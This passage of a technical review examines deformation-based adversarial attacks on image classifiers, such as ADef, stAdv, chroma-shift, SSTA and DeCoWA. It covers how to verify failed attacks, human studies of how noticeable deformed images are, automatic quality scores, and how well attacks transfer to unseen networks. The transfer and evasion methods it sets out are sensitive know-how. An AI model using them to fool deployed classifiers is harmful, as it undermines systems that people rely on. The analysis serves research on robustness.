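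ADef's smoothing experiment is also hard to interpret. ADef failed more often with a wider filter, which leaves fewer independent directions, but in those cases there may have been no adversarial field that was smooth enough and within the limit.

In another apparent test, Alcorn and colleagues used gradients from a differentiable renderer and reached the chosen label more often when they replaced a single set of rotations with 50 successive rotations. The extra parameters created no new poses, however. With 50 rotations changing at once, each step may just have turned the object further.

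### What a failed attack proves

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the deformed image through the classifier. When an attack fails, a search with a different start, step size or number of steps might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified 63% of images correctly against rotations and shifts found by gradient steps, but its worst-case accuracy was at most 2.8%.

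Theau and Ducoffe conclude too much from failed attacks when they say that reaching the 45-degree limit without success establishes "a guaranteed robustness zone". APGD reached that limit at most distances from the runway, but GeoRobust made at least 90% of the position estimates fail with limits of about 15 degrees at close range and 30 degrees farther away.

Even a global search can be inconclusive. In one test of a ResNet-50, GeoRobust found no fooling transformation for 54.0% of photographs but could verify only 31.1% as robust, leaving 22.9% undecided. Its verification also relies on an estimate of how fast the loss can change, based on the transformations tested so far. If the loss changes faster between those transformations, GeoRobust can verify a photograph as robust even though a fooling transformation exists.

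The same caution applies to full fields. ADef failed on 46% and 55% of the digits on two MNIST networks that Alaifari and colleagues had trained with ADef deformations. Those digits may be robust, or the linear steps may have led ADef away from a field that would have fooled the network. stAdv can also fail because a large λ makes the unchanged image the best solution.

Testing a grid of rotations and shifts takes little compute and can reveal such failures, since each rotation or shift is also a displacement field. On an MNIST digit, a limit of 3 pixels allows rotations of up to about 9 degrees, if reading points may leave the frame. If one of these rotations fools the classifier after the full-field search has failed, the search missed a deformation that works. If no transformation in the grid fools it, the digit may still be vulnerable to an irregular deformation. Ruling out every transformation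 in a continuous range requires a proof, such as those that Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compute for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*.

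## How natural the deformed images look

A deformed image that fools a classifier is an adversarial example only if a person would still label it correctly. Many papers go further and call their images natural, realistic or imperceptible, often without distinguishing these words, which can refer to three different properties. A deformed image is indistinguishable if people cannot tell it from the original. It is believable if people who see it by itself take it for an ordinary picture. It preserves the class if people give it the same label as the original.

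Indistinguishability is a stricter property than being believable or keeping the original class, because an image that nobody can tell from a clear original must also have the other two properties. A photograph shifted 20 pixels to the left is believable and keeps its class, but anyone who sees it next to the original can tell the two apart. An image can also have only one of the weaker properties. A picture of a car with ragged edges still shows a car but doesn't look like an ordinary photograph, and a neat 4 that has turned into a neat 9 is believable but has lost its class.

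Laidlaw and colleagues define an attack by this strict property. They assume a perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which measures how different two images look to people, and allow an altered version x′ of an image x only if d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. The threshold ε* can vary from image to image. A conspicuous sticker on a traffic sign would break this rule, but the contest Brown and colleagues proposed would allow it as long as people agreed on what the picture showed.

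### When a 4 starts to become a 9

Alaifari and colleagues compared the network's answers with the original labels and did not ask people to read the deformed digits. If people now read the 4 whose top ADef curved as a 9, then the network's answer of 9 is right and the attack has failed, but the attack still counts as a success. ADef's success rate on digits is therefore an upper limit on how often it makes real adversarial examples.

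The limit on maximum displacement doesn't rule such cases out. With a limit of 3 pixels, each blank pixel can take its value from ink up to 3 pixels away, so a displacement field can fill a gap six pixels wide. That is more than a fifth of the width of an MNIST image and enough to close the top of a narrow, open 4. But the average maximum displacement on digits was only about 1.1 pixels, which can close a gap of two pixels, so most of the deformed digits probably kept their class.

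In the same set of pictures, ADef also changed one digit that the network had misclassified so that the network labelled it correctly. Such digits do not count towards the success rate.

Xiao and colleagues say that stAdv's digits clearly still belong to their original classes, and that people barely notice the deformations because ordinary handwriting varies in similar ways. This is a good argument that the digits look believable, but it is weak evidence that they keep their class, because handwriting also varies in the features that separate a 4 from a 9. stAdv also steers each digit towards a chosen wrong class without any limit on displacement. Its deformation fields for digits had an average ℓ2 size about 245 times as large as those for photographs, measured in the same unit, so human judgements of the photographs are weak evidence about the digits.

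Deformation is much less likely to change the true class of a photograph. For example, moving parts of a 299-pixel picture of a fig by 0.6 pixels will not make it look like a grocery store.

### Choosing the more realistic picture

Xiao and colleagues recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge how realistic stAdv's deformed photographs look. They deformed 600 photographs from a collection that resembles ImageNet. In each trial, an original and its deformed version appeared side by side for two seconds, and the participant then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each participant could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five answers.

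In 2,740 answers, people chose the deformed picture as the more realistic one 47.01% of the time (± 1.96 percentage points). Random guessing would give 50% on average. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

The paper does not explain the margin, but it fits a 95% confidence interval, because 2,740 independent answers would give a margin of about 1.9 points. The interval then runs from 45.1% to 49.0%, which excludes 50%, so people did slightly better than chance. If they spotted the deformed picture in a share d of the trials and guessed in the others, they would choose it only when they guessed wrong, in (1 − d)/2 of all trials. Setting this equal to 47.01% gives a d of about 6%.

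An average like this can hide a few bad images. If 36 of the 600 images had been so distorted that nobody chose them, and the other 564 had been flawless, the result would also have been 47%.

The participants also had to judge realism, and two pictures can look different but equally realistic. If a photograph were shifted by 20 pixels, everyone would see the difference but would still have to guess which picture was the original. The result is therefore better evidence that the deformed images are believable than that they are indistinguishable from the originals. It is fairly strong evidence of believability because a flaw is easier to notice next to the original, although two seconds is a short time to look for one.

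### Deciding whether two pictures are the same

Laidlaw and colleagues used a stricter test, asking participants whether two pictures were the same or different. Each picture appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. The study covered seven attacks, each with a small, a medium and a large bound, and collected about 14,000 answers.

The table gives the results for stAdv and three other attacks, in the order small, medium, large. For stAdv, the bounds on the displacement field were 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. The success rates are for networks trained on the same attack, and they include images that the networks misclassified before the attack.

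| Attack | Pairs marked "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 8%, 17%, 37% | 28.1%, 34.7%, 55.4% |
| Noise with an ℓ∞ limit | 7%, 11%, 39% | 30.4%, 44.3%, 55.7% |
| Noise with an ℓ2 limit | 8%, 12%, 51% | 40.6%, 59.0%, 88.5% |
| ReColorAdv (changes colours) | 14%, 42%, 75% | 14.8%, 30.8%, 71.1% |

Some pairs showed the same picture twice, and people marked 4.1% of these as different. If they made this mistake equally often whenever they saw no change, they noticed stAdv's deformations in about 4%, 13% and 34% of pairs.

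The success rates also need correcting, because the network trained on stAdv was already wrong on 22.9% of unaltered photographs. If those stayed wrong, the attack at the medium bound turned about 15% of the network's correct answers into wrong ones. If the same network was used at all three bounds, the figure is about 7% at the small bound and 42% at the large one. To fool this network often, an attacker therefore has to use deformations that people notice in about a third of cases.

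#### Why 47% and 37% do not conflict

The two studies used different questions and very different deformations. A slightly shifted photograph counts as changed in the same-or-different test, but the shift does not make it less likely to be chosen as the more realistic picture.

Xiao and colleagues attacked an undefended network and looked for the smallest deformation that produced the target class. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a bound on the deformation and attacked networks already trained to withstand such deformations. An attack with a fixed bound raises the loss as far as it can within that bound, so it tends to use most of the displacement allowed.

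If both papers use coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, the smallest bound, 0.025, is more than 100 times the average ℓ2 size of stAdv's original fields on photographs. This compares a bound with an average, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

#### Deformation compared with noise

Xiao and colleagues show deformed images beside noisy ones and say that the deformed ones look more realistic. In the digit images, the noise changes pixels by up to 30% of the full range. This noise is easy to see on a plain background, where a deformation cannot add anything.

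Deformation had no such advantage on the photographs in the same-or-different test. At the large bounds, stAdv and ℓ∞ noise were almost equally noticeable and had almost the same success rates. At the medium bounds, the noise was less noticeable and more successful than stAdv. The success rates also depend on how well training worked against each attack, so they don't measure attack strength alone. Even so, the study doesn't support the idea that people overlook deformations of photographs more easily than noise.

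#### A distance that imitates people

No formula gives the perceptual distance d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a neural network's internal activations for two images. At each position in a layer, the network has one value per channel. LPIPS scales this vector of values to length 1, so that only their proportions matter, and gives each position less weight in larger layers. The LPIPS distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images' scaled values across all layers.

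Suppose a network has one position and two channels. If one image gives the values 3 and 4, they become 0.6 and 0.8 when scaled to unit length. If the other gives 4 and 3, they become 0.8 and 0.6, and the distance between the images is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. An image that gives 6 and 8 would be at distance zero from the first, because its values are in the same proportion.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with the share of image pairs that people marked as different (r = 0.94) across the attacks and bounds they studied. They computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an older and fairly small network. Even a network with random weights did better than the ℓ2 distance between pixels.

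### Moving only the colours

People are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, use this to make deformation harder to notice. They convert the image to YUV, a format with one channel for brightness and two for colour, and apply the displacement field only to the colour channels. For example, a red car on a grey road keeps its outline, but a little red spreads over the edge.

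The method needs no smoothness penalty, because it does not move the outlines that would look ragged if they moved. A second version keeps each component of the displacement below one pixel by passing it through the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

Unlike an ordinary deformation, a chroma-shift can produce invalid pixel values. If a black pixel takes the chroma of a pure red neighbour, its green and blue values are about −0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software would have to raise them to zero, which would change the brightness that the method is meant to preserve.

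The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10, where any wrong label counted as a success, and on 903 ImageNet-like photographs, where the attacker had to produce a chosen label. Aydin and colleagues do not say whether the success rates include images misclassified before the attack. The LPIPS averages cover only images that fooled the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | Photograph success | Photograph LPIPS |
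|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Chroma-shift | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Chroma-shift below one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| Carlini and Wagner's noise attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Moving only the colours cut the LPIPS distance by more than half with little or no loss of success. But the noise attack did at least as well on CIFAR-10, with a distance of 0.006 and a success rate of 100%. On photographs, chroma-shift had a smaller distance but a lower success rate than the noise attack. Chroma-shift cannot change a greyscale image, and Aydin and colleagues had left out images with little colour, which were about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the photographs.

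They then asked 77 people to compare pairs of pictures without a time limit. The left picture was always an original, and the right one was either the same original, its stAdv version or its chroma-shift version. Participants had to say whether the right picture was the same or slightly distorted. They answered "the same" for 87.01% of pairs with two originals, 77.53% of pairs with chroma-shift and 50.51% of pairs with stAdv. After correcting for mistakes on identical pairs, this means that people noticed the distortion in about 11% of the chroma-shift images and 42% of the stAdv images.

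The gap between the two attacks is large, but the study used only ten photographs, so a few easy or difficult ones could have strongly affected the result. The paper reports 1,860 answers in total, but its percentages fit better with 770 answers for each kind of pair, the number 77 people would give if each judged all ten photographs.

### Moving only the main object

*SSTA* still deforms the brightness channel but restricts the deformation to part of the image. A detector first scores each pixel from 0 to 255 by how clearly it belongs to the main object. The attack begins with a high threshold, such as 250, and deforms only the pixels that score above it. If it does not succeed within a set number of steps, it lowers the threshold to enlarge the region. *SSTA* also replaces the smoothness penalty with a limit on the displacement field, and this limit also changes during the search.

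The attack, SSTA, fooled five networks on 99.86% to 100% of photographs, but the paper does not say whether this counts images misclassified beforehand. The average LPIPS distance was 0.0038, compared with 0.0135 for chroma-shift and 0.1595 for stAdv. The mean squared errors correspond to typical changes of about 1.5 grey levels per pixel for SSTA, 4.9 for chroma-shift and 9.8 for stAdv. Some of this advantage arises simply because SSTA leaves every pixel outside the deformed region unchanged. The paper mistakenly treats higher values of NIQE, one of its ten quality measures, as better, although good images normally get low values.

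In the human study, more than 20 people could look at each of 50 photographs for up to 100 seconds and zoom in as much as they liked. They judged 88.98% of the SSTA images to be unmodified, but recognized about 30% of the chroma-shift images and more than 90% of the stAdv images as modified.

The stAdv images in this comparison were probably much worse than those in other studies. Their LPIPS distance of 0.1595 is more than seven times the 0.021 that Aydin and colleagues measured for stAdv, even though both groups used photographs from the same collection. The figures for chroma-shift differ much less, at 0.0135 and 0.009, so a different way of calculating LPIPS probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The smoothness penalty may have had a lower weight in this comparison, or the optimization may have stopped while the deformation field was still rough. Participants could see several altered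 versions of a photograph at once, and a badly distorted stAdv version would make the SSTA version beside it look better.

The table below compares the four human tests of stAdv. The first three figures are estimates corrected for guesses or mistakes, and the last is raw.

| Question | Viewing conditions | Deformed images noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Which picture is more realistic? | Side by side for 2 seconds | 6% |
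| Are the pictures the same? | One after the other, 1 second each | 4% to 34%, depending on the bound |
| Is this picture the same or slightly distorted? | No time limit | 42% |
| Is this picture the same as the clean one? | Up to 100 seconds, with enlargement | More than 90% |

People noticed more when they had more time, but the question, the photographs and the strength of the deformation also changed, so the differences cannot be attributed to viewing time alone. The low figure in the two-second test comes from a quick glance at the mildest version of the attack.

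### Judging pictures one at a time

An attacker rarely has to show the altered image next to the original, so it also matters whether the image looks suspicious on its own. Fazlija and colleagues designed the SCOOTER protocol (2025) to measure this. Participants see one image at a time and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

Each participant first takes a colour blindness test and then a comprehension test, in which they must pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, they rate 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention-check pictures. Three of the checks are obviously damaged, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The results exclude anyone who fails two or more checks. The photographs are drawn at random, so a participant seldom sees both versions of the same one.

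#### Testing for equality

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by more than a tolerance of 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two averages are equal, so it may fail to find a difference just because the study was too small.

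The same reasoning applies to the two-second test of stAdv. If its margin is a 95% interval, the 47.01% result would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of five percentage points around 50% but fail one with a tolerance of four. Xiao and colleagues set no tolerance in advance, so whether their images count as equal to the originals depends on the tolerance a reader chooses.

#### Six attacks that people noticed

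Fazlija and colleagues collected complete ratings from 346 people for three colour attacks and three attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Every attack had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against noise. The network had labelled every photograph correctly before the attacks, so the success rates don't include mistakes it was already making.

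| Attack | Type | Success rate | Average rating of altered pictures | Average rating of real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

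All six attacks failed the equivalence test. AdvPP came closest, but its gap of 1.1 points was more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP also made people more suspicious of real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59. Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often, but people were most confident in calling its pictures modified.

The study did not include a deformation attack, so it provides no direct evidence about ADef or stAdv. A small, smooth deformation would probably look more natural than a strange colour, because a viewer without the original does not know exactly where each edge should be. Deformations would be harder to hide in straight lines, printed text and faces. However, an attacker would probably need larger deformations to fool the hardened network than an ordinary one.

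The protocol's comprehension test would also need to change, because participants learn to look for the wrong faults from its recoloured, filtered and noisy pictures. A test of deformations would need examples with bent lines or ragged edges, and could omit the colour-blindness check.

### Quality scores for ADef

ADef's designers judged the deformed photographs by eye and ran no human study. Chen and colleagues later measured ADef's images with five automatic quality scores (their tables mostly misspell the attack as "ADer"). These are no-reference scores, meaning that a network trained on human ratings of photographs predicts how highly people would rate the altered image without comparing it to the original. Higher is better on all five. The table also includes the Adversarial Content Attack, which Chen and colleagues developed.

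| Score | Unaltered photographs | ADef | Adversarial Content Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIMA-AVA | 5.15 | 4.89 | 5.54 |
| HyperIQA | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.691 |
| MUSIQ-AVA | 4.07 | 3.89 | 4.37 |
| MUSIQ-KonIQ | 52.66 | 47.39 | 56.08 |
| TReS | 82.01 | 72.10 | 85.11 |

ADef lowered every score by 4% to 12%. Among the nine attacks compared, it came second to last on NIMA-AVA, in the middle on MUSIQ-AVA and third to last on the other three. These results fit poorly with the claim by Alaifari and colleagues that their deformed photographs are not visibly different. Blur is one possible cause, since ADef interpolates the image again in every round. Slight blur may lower a quality score even when a person would attribute it to the camera.

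No-reference scores also miss faults that people would object to. Without the original, a network cannot detect whether an object has moved or changed proportions. If an attack turned a sharp picture of one bird into an equally sharp picture of another, the score might not fall, even though the class had changed.

Images from the Adversarial Content Attack score higher than the unaltered photographs on all five measures. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the retouched pictures in the data used to learn the scores, which mean that changes resembling retouching raise a score. Yet participants in the SCOOTER study gave this attack's images an average of −1.16. The images in the two studies differed, because Chen and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and Fazlija and colleagues attacked a hardened one. Still, a score that can rank altered pictures above real photographs measures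 attractiveness more than authenticity, so ADef's lower scores do not prove that people would notice its deformations.

Other kinds of scores have similar problems. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures into one ranking, which put Natural Color Fool first even though people had rated its pictures lowest. They also tested 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original. Even the most consistent of these, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings of individual pictures.

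That is far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS, but they correlated averages over many pictures, and their attacks ranged from barely visible to obvious. Averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual pictures. So a distance such as LPIPS can be useful for comparing an attack's settings and still fail to predict whether people will accept a particular deformed photograph.

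A language model was not a good substitute for human raters. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack and takes each participant about 18 minutes, so it would not be expensive to run the same study on ADef and stAdv.

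## Whether the deformed images fool other models

An attacker who cannot see a model's gradients can make an adversarial image on a surrogate model and try it on the target, but images made with ADef seldom fool a second model. Chen and colleagues used ADef to deform 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of four surrogates, then ran each set of images through nine other networks. On average, those networks mislabelled 8.0% to 9.4% of the deformed photographs, compared with more than 6% of the originals.

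### ADef on nine unfamiliar networks

The test used six convolutional networks and four transformers, which use self-attention to relate distant parts of an image to one another. The ten models' average error on unaltered photographs was 6.83%. The averages for deformed photographs exclude the surrogate, so the table also excludes it from the baseline to make the comparison fair.

| Surrogate | Unaltered photographs mislabelled by the other nine | Mislabelled after ADef | Increase (points) |
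|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-s | 6.72% | 8.27% | 1.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 6.24% | 7.99% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.81% | 9.09% | 2.3 |
| ViT-B | 6.60% | 9.41% | 2.8 |

An increase of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points means that a typical network mislabels 15 to 28 more photographs out of 1,000. A deformation can also correct an existing error, so the number of newly mislabelled photographs could be somewhat higher than this net figure.

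Part of the increase may have nothing to do with the attack. When Chen and colleagues passed the photographs through a diffusion model and back without attacking them, the average error over all ten networks rose from 6.83% to 7.36%. The slight blur from ADef's repeated interpolation could likewise make a network mislabel a few more images, whatever the direction of the displacement. The comparison did not include random deformations of the same size, which would show how much of the increase comes from the gradient.

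Whether the two models had related architectures made little difference. Photographs deformed to fool ResNet-50 raised the error of ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, by 2.2 points, about the same as the average over all nine targets. Across all pairs, the increase ranged from 0.3 points (ResNet-50 to ViT-B) to 4.6 points (ViT-B to MobileViT-s).

Chen and colleagues also tested eleven defended networks on the photographs deformed using ViT-B. The average error rose from 6.77% to 10.26%, a larger increase than on undefended networks. One defence, which reduces the number of brightness levels in the image, accounts for the difference. Under it, the error rose from 17.6% to 27.5%, while the average increase on the other ten networks was 2.8 points, the same as on undefended networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that this defence makes the attack easier by lowering the network's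 confidence in the correct class.

Two of the eleven networks were ResNets whose training had made them rely less on texture. If ADef changed shapes in a way that matters to classifiers in general, these two should be especially vulnerable to it. Their error rates rose by 1.9 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Nobody asked people to label the photographs that ADef deformed, but nine networks that the attack had not targeted labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. This weak transfer counts in ADef's favour, because it would be unlikely if the deformations had changed what many of the photographs showed.

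### Attacks that transfer better

ADef fooled unfamiliar networks less often than every other unrestricted attack in the comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest average over the four surrogates. These averages again exclude the surrogate but include photographs that the networks mislabelled before the attack. Chen and colleagues measured the times on one Nvidia A100 processor, with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate.

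| Attack | What it changes | Mislabelled by other networks | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | Shape | 8.0% to 9.4% | 0.41 |
| ACE | Colour | 11.5% to 15.3% | 6.64 |
| ColorFool | Colour | 13.5% to 24.6% | 12.18 |
| ReColorAdv | Colour | 15.7% to 23.7% | 3.86 |
| tAdv | Texture | 18.7% to 26.0% | 4.88 |
| cAdv | Colour | 24.6% to 32.0% | 18.67 |
| SAE | Colour | 32.9% to 37.1% | 8.80 |
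| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 35.4% to 41.9% | 10.45 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | Several, through a diffusion model | 54.4% to 59.5% | 125.33 |

Chen and colleagues' Adversarial Content Attack first runs a diffusion model's denoising process backwards to find the noise from which the model would generate the given photograph. This takes 60 seconds. The attack then adjusts that noise over ten rounds so that the regenerated picture fools the surrogate, which takes another 65 seconds. Computing the gradient through all 50 denoising steps would need too much memory, so the attack replaces that part of the chain rule with a constant.

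ADef is about 300 times faster than the diffusion attack. With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, ADef takes about 24 seconds of computing for each extra photograph that a typical target mislabels, and the diffusion attack takes about 260. The time saved is useful only to an attacker who has many photographs and doesn't care which of them are mislabelled, and that attacker could instead pick from the 6% that the target already gets wrong. An attacker who needs a particular photograph mislabelled would usually fail with ADef.

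The attacks with stronger results produce less natural images. In the SCOOTER study, people noticed the changes made by both Natural Color Fool and the diffusion attack, although the attacks there targeted a hardened network. A large change can also fool many networks because it makes the picture hard to recognise. In the extreme case, an attacker who replaced a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would get perfect transfer, but only because the networks correctly labelled the cat. Chen and colleagues show examples in which their diffusion attack altered the main subject. Some of its successes may therefore not be adversarial examples, and finding out how many would require testing whether people still give the pictures their original labels.

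They say the attack succeeds because it searches among natural-looking images, which do not depend on any classifier's architecture. They add that the diffusion model contains self-attention, so it partly resembles the target models that are transformers.

### Why a minimal deformation stays with its surrogate

ADef stops as soon as the image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and other networks have different boundaries. In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) give this as part of the reason that unrestricted attacks that minimize the change to an image transfer poorly.

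The linear model behind ADef gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a wrong class trails by 0.6 points on both the surrogate and the target. Let α(u) be the derivative of the surrogate's score gap with respect to the displacement at pixel u, and β(u) the same derivative for the target. An unsmoothed ADef step is τ(u) = 0.6 · α(u) / Σ ‖α(u)‖₂², which closes the gap on the surrogate. On the target, it adds

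0.6 · Σ α(u) · β(u) / Σ ‖α(u)‖₂²

If the two sets of derivatives have the same overall length, this equals 0.6ρ, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. With ρ = 0.2, the step closes a fifth of the target's gap, so the field would have to be five times as long to close all of it. ADef's average maximum displacement on ResNet-101 was 0.56 pixels, so the attacker would need about 2.8 pixels, just inside ADef's limit of 3. With ρ = 0.1, the attacker would need 5.6 pixels. The true values of ρ are unknown, and the linear model is unreliable at such distances.

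Noise attacks that transfer well keep changing the image after it crosses the decision boundary. A standard one, MI-FGSM, takes ten steps in the direction of the gradient's sign and uses momentum, so each step also follows the earlier gradients. It may change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 grey levels. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran it on ResNet-50, and Inception-v3 mislabelled 53.0% of the resulting images. Inception-v3 mislabelled only 7.7% of the images that ADef produced from ResNet-50.

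These attacks differ greatly in how far they exceed the minimum change needed to fool a model. DeepFool, the noise attack that ADef is based on, needed an average change of 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, or roughly a quarter of a grey level per pixel if pixels average half brightness. MI-FGSM's limit of 16 levels is dozens of times larger. Comparing ADef with MI-FGSM therefore doesn't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its size, and DeepFool would be a fairer comparison. Displacements also can't be scaled up as much, since sixty times ADef's average on ResNet-101 would be 34 pixels, enough to ruin most photographs.

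#### ADef's failures on the surrogate explain little

A better-configured ADef might have fooled the other networks more often, but probably not by much. Even the surrogates mislabelled only 56% to 82% of the photographs it deformed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack raised the error rate by 48.7 points on ResNet-50 and by 2.3 points on the other networks, about 5% as much. For the other surrogates, this share was 2% to 4%. If ADef had fooled the surrogate on every photograph and the same share had carried over, the other networks' error rate would have risen by 2 to 4.4 points.

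Other attacks also show that fooling the surrogate does not guarantee fooling other models. ACE, which adjusts a colour filter, made the surrogates mislabel about 99% of photographs, but its success rate on other models averaged only 11.5% to 15.3%. Natural Color Fool fooled its surrogates less often, at 74.5% to 93.2%, but fooled other models about three times as often as ACE did.

#### Going past the boundary on purpose

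Liu and colleagues propose a way to choose how much to change each image. The attacker divides the available models into a training group and a validation group and computes the attack only on the training group. The limit on the change starts small and rises in equal steps. After each step, the attacker checks the probability the validation models give the correct class and stops once it falls below a threshold. Images that are harder to push across a decision boundary therefore get larger changes, up to a maximum.

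When applied to noise, this method raised transfer success by up to 16 percentage points, with the same average score for keeping changes small. It won a 2021 contest in unrestricted attacks on ImageNet, ahead of 1,558 other teams. Liu and colleagues applied it to noise and to changes of style, but it works with any attack that has an adjustable limit. With displacement fields, an attacker could raise the maximum displacement from 0.5 to 3 pixels in six steps and stop as soon as the validation models stopped predicting the correct class. This would keep the deformation no larger than necessary, but it would not help if 3 pixels were too few.

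#### One attack is not a family

Chen and colleagues cite stAdv but did not test it, so their results support conclusions only about ADef at its default settings, not about shape-based attacks in general. The original stAdv of Xiao and colleagues would probably also transfer poorly, because its search, like ADef's, ends at the decision boundary. A positive confidence parameter would push the image further past the boundary, and later versions of stAdv with a fixed displacement limit might do the same.

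Most published tests of stronger deformations do not measure whether the images fool other models. Laidlaw and colleagues used fixed limits, but with full access to the attacked model. In *SSTA*'s experiments, stAdv fooled each of five ImageNet networks on 100% of photographs, and its images were far from the originals by perceptual distance, but each network was tested only on images made against it. Testing each set of images on the other four networks would have given twenty transfer rates for large deformations.

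Those rates are likely to be higher than ADef's, because large deformations cause classifiers to make errors even when nobody optimizes them. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, a single random rotation and shift, chosen without a surrogate, lowered a network's ImageNet accuracy by 12.6 points. ADef's images lowered other networks' accuracy by at most 2.8 points on average. However, the rotations went up to 30 degrees, and anyone who saw the original would notice them.

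### Warping the image to compute better noise

Some attacks with "warping" or "deformation" in their names transfer very well to other models, but they don't deform the final image. They add ordinary noise to it and use random warps only while computing that noise. A gradient computed on a single unwarped image depends on details peculiar to the surrogate model. Randomly warping the image before each gradient computation forces the noise to work on many versions of the image, so it fits those details less closely.

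In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack, DeCoWA, to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. Two small experiments motivated it. When they blurred random patches of an image, the accuracy of the convolutional ResNet-50 fell sharply, while the transformer DeiT-B held up. When they enlarged a single small patch to fill the image, ResNet-50 did better. They concluded that convolutional networks depend too much on local detail, so noise computed on them should transfer better if the local detail keeps changing.

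DeCoWA moves a small set of control points by random amounts and interpolates a smooth displacement field between them, using a thin-plate spline, a formula that imitates the bending of a thin metal sheet. A random warp can ruin the picture. DeCoWA therefore first takes a gradient step on the control points to lower the surrogate's loss, which makes the warped picture easier to recognise. It then computes the gradient for the noise through the adjusted warp and updates the noise in the direction that raises the loss. In symbols, the attacker solves

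max over δ, min over ξ, of L(S(T(x + δ; ξ)), y)

where δ is the noise, with an ℓ∞ limit, ξ the shifts of the control points, T the warp, S the surrogate, L its loss and y the correct label. The gradient with respect to displacement thus has the opposite purpose from its purpose in ADef and stAdv, since it repairs the picture instead of breaking it. Lin and colleagues themselves contrast their noise with the spatial perturbation of stAdv. They also adapted the method to video and audio.

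When Liang and colleagues retested DeCoWA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, four transformers mislabelled 41.1% to 68.6% of the images. The average over the seven networks other than ResNet-50 was 73.9%. They report a higher average, 77.2%, because they include ResNet-50 itself, which mislabelled all of them.

#### Elastic and perspective warps

Liang and colleagues also compared different kinds of warp. Each attack used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and noise of up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the share of images that ConViT, a transformer, mislabelled, including any it would have mislabelled without noise.

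| Warp used while computing the noise | Free parameters | Mislabelled by ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% |
| Elastic | Two per pixel, then smoothed | 23.0% |
| Thin-plate spline | 18 | 37.5% |
| Affine | 6 | 41.3% |
| Perspective | 8 | 49.3% |

An elastic warp shifts each pixel by a random vector, with the vectors blurred so that neighbouring pixels move together. It most closely resembles the deformations of ADef and stAdv, and it helped least. A perspective warp moves the four corners of the image independently, as if the camera had moved, and keeps straight lines straight. An affine warp also keeps parallel lines parallel.

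Liang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each alternative, and the best elastic warp still averaged below 70% success over eight networks, compared with 80.7% for the perspective warp, so one badly chosen strength does not explain the ranking. Both averages include the surrogate. Liang and colleagues think that bending straight lines and distorting objects makes the gradient unreliable, but they infer this from the success rates and did not measure the gradients. DeCoWA's success rate on ConViT was 41.1%, slightly above the 37.5% for uncontrolled thin-plate splines. This fits the idea that warps work better when they leave the image recognisable, but the two attacks may have differed in other settings.

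The perspective warps that worked best were very large for a deformation attack. In a photograph 299 pixels wide, each corner could move by up to 90 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Such a warp would be obvious to a viewer, but this doesn't matter because it never appears in the final image. The success of these attacks is evidence about noise that survives deformation and doesn't measure how well deformations themselves transfer.

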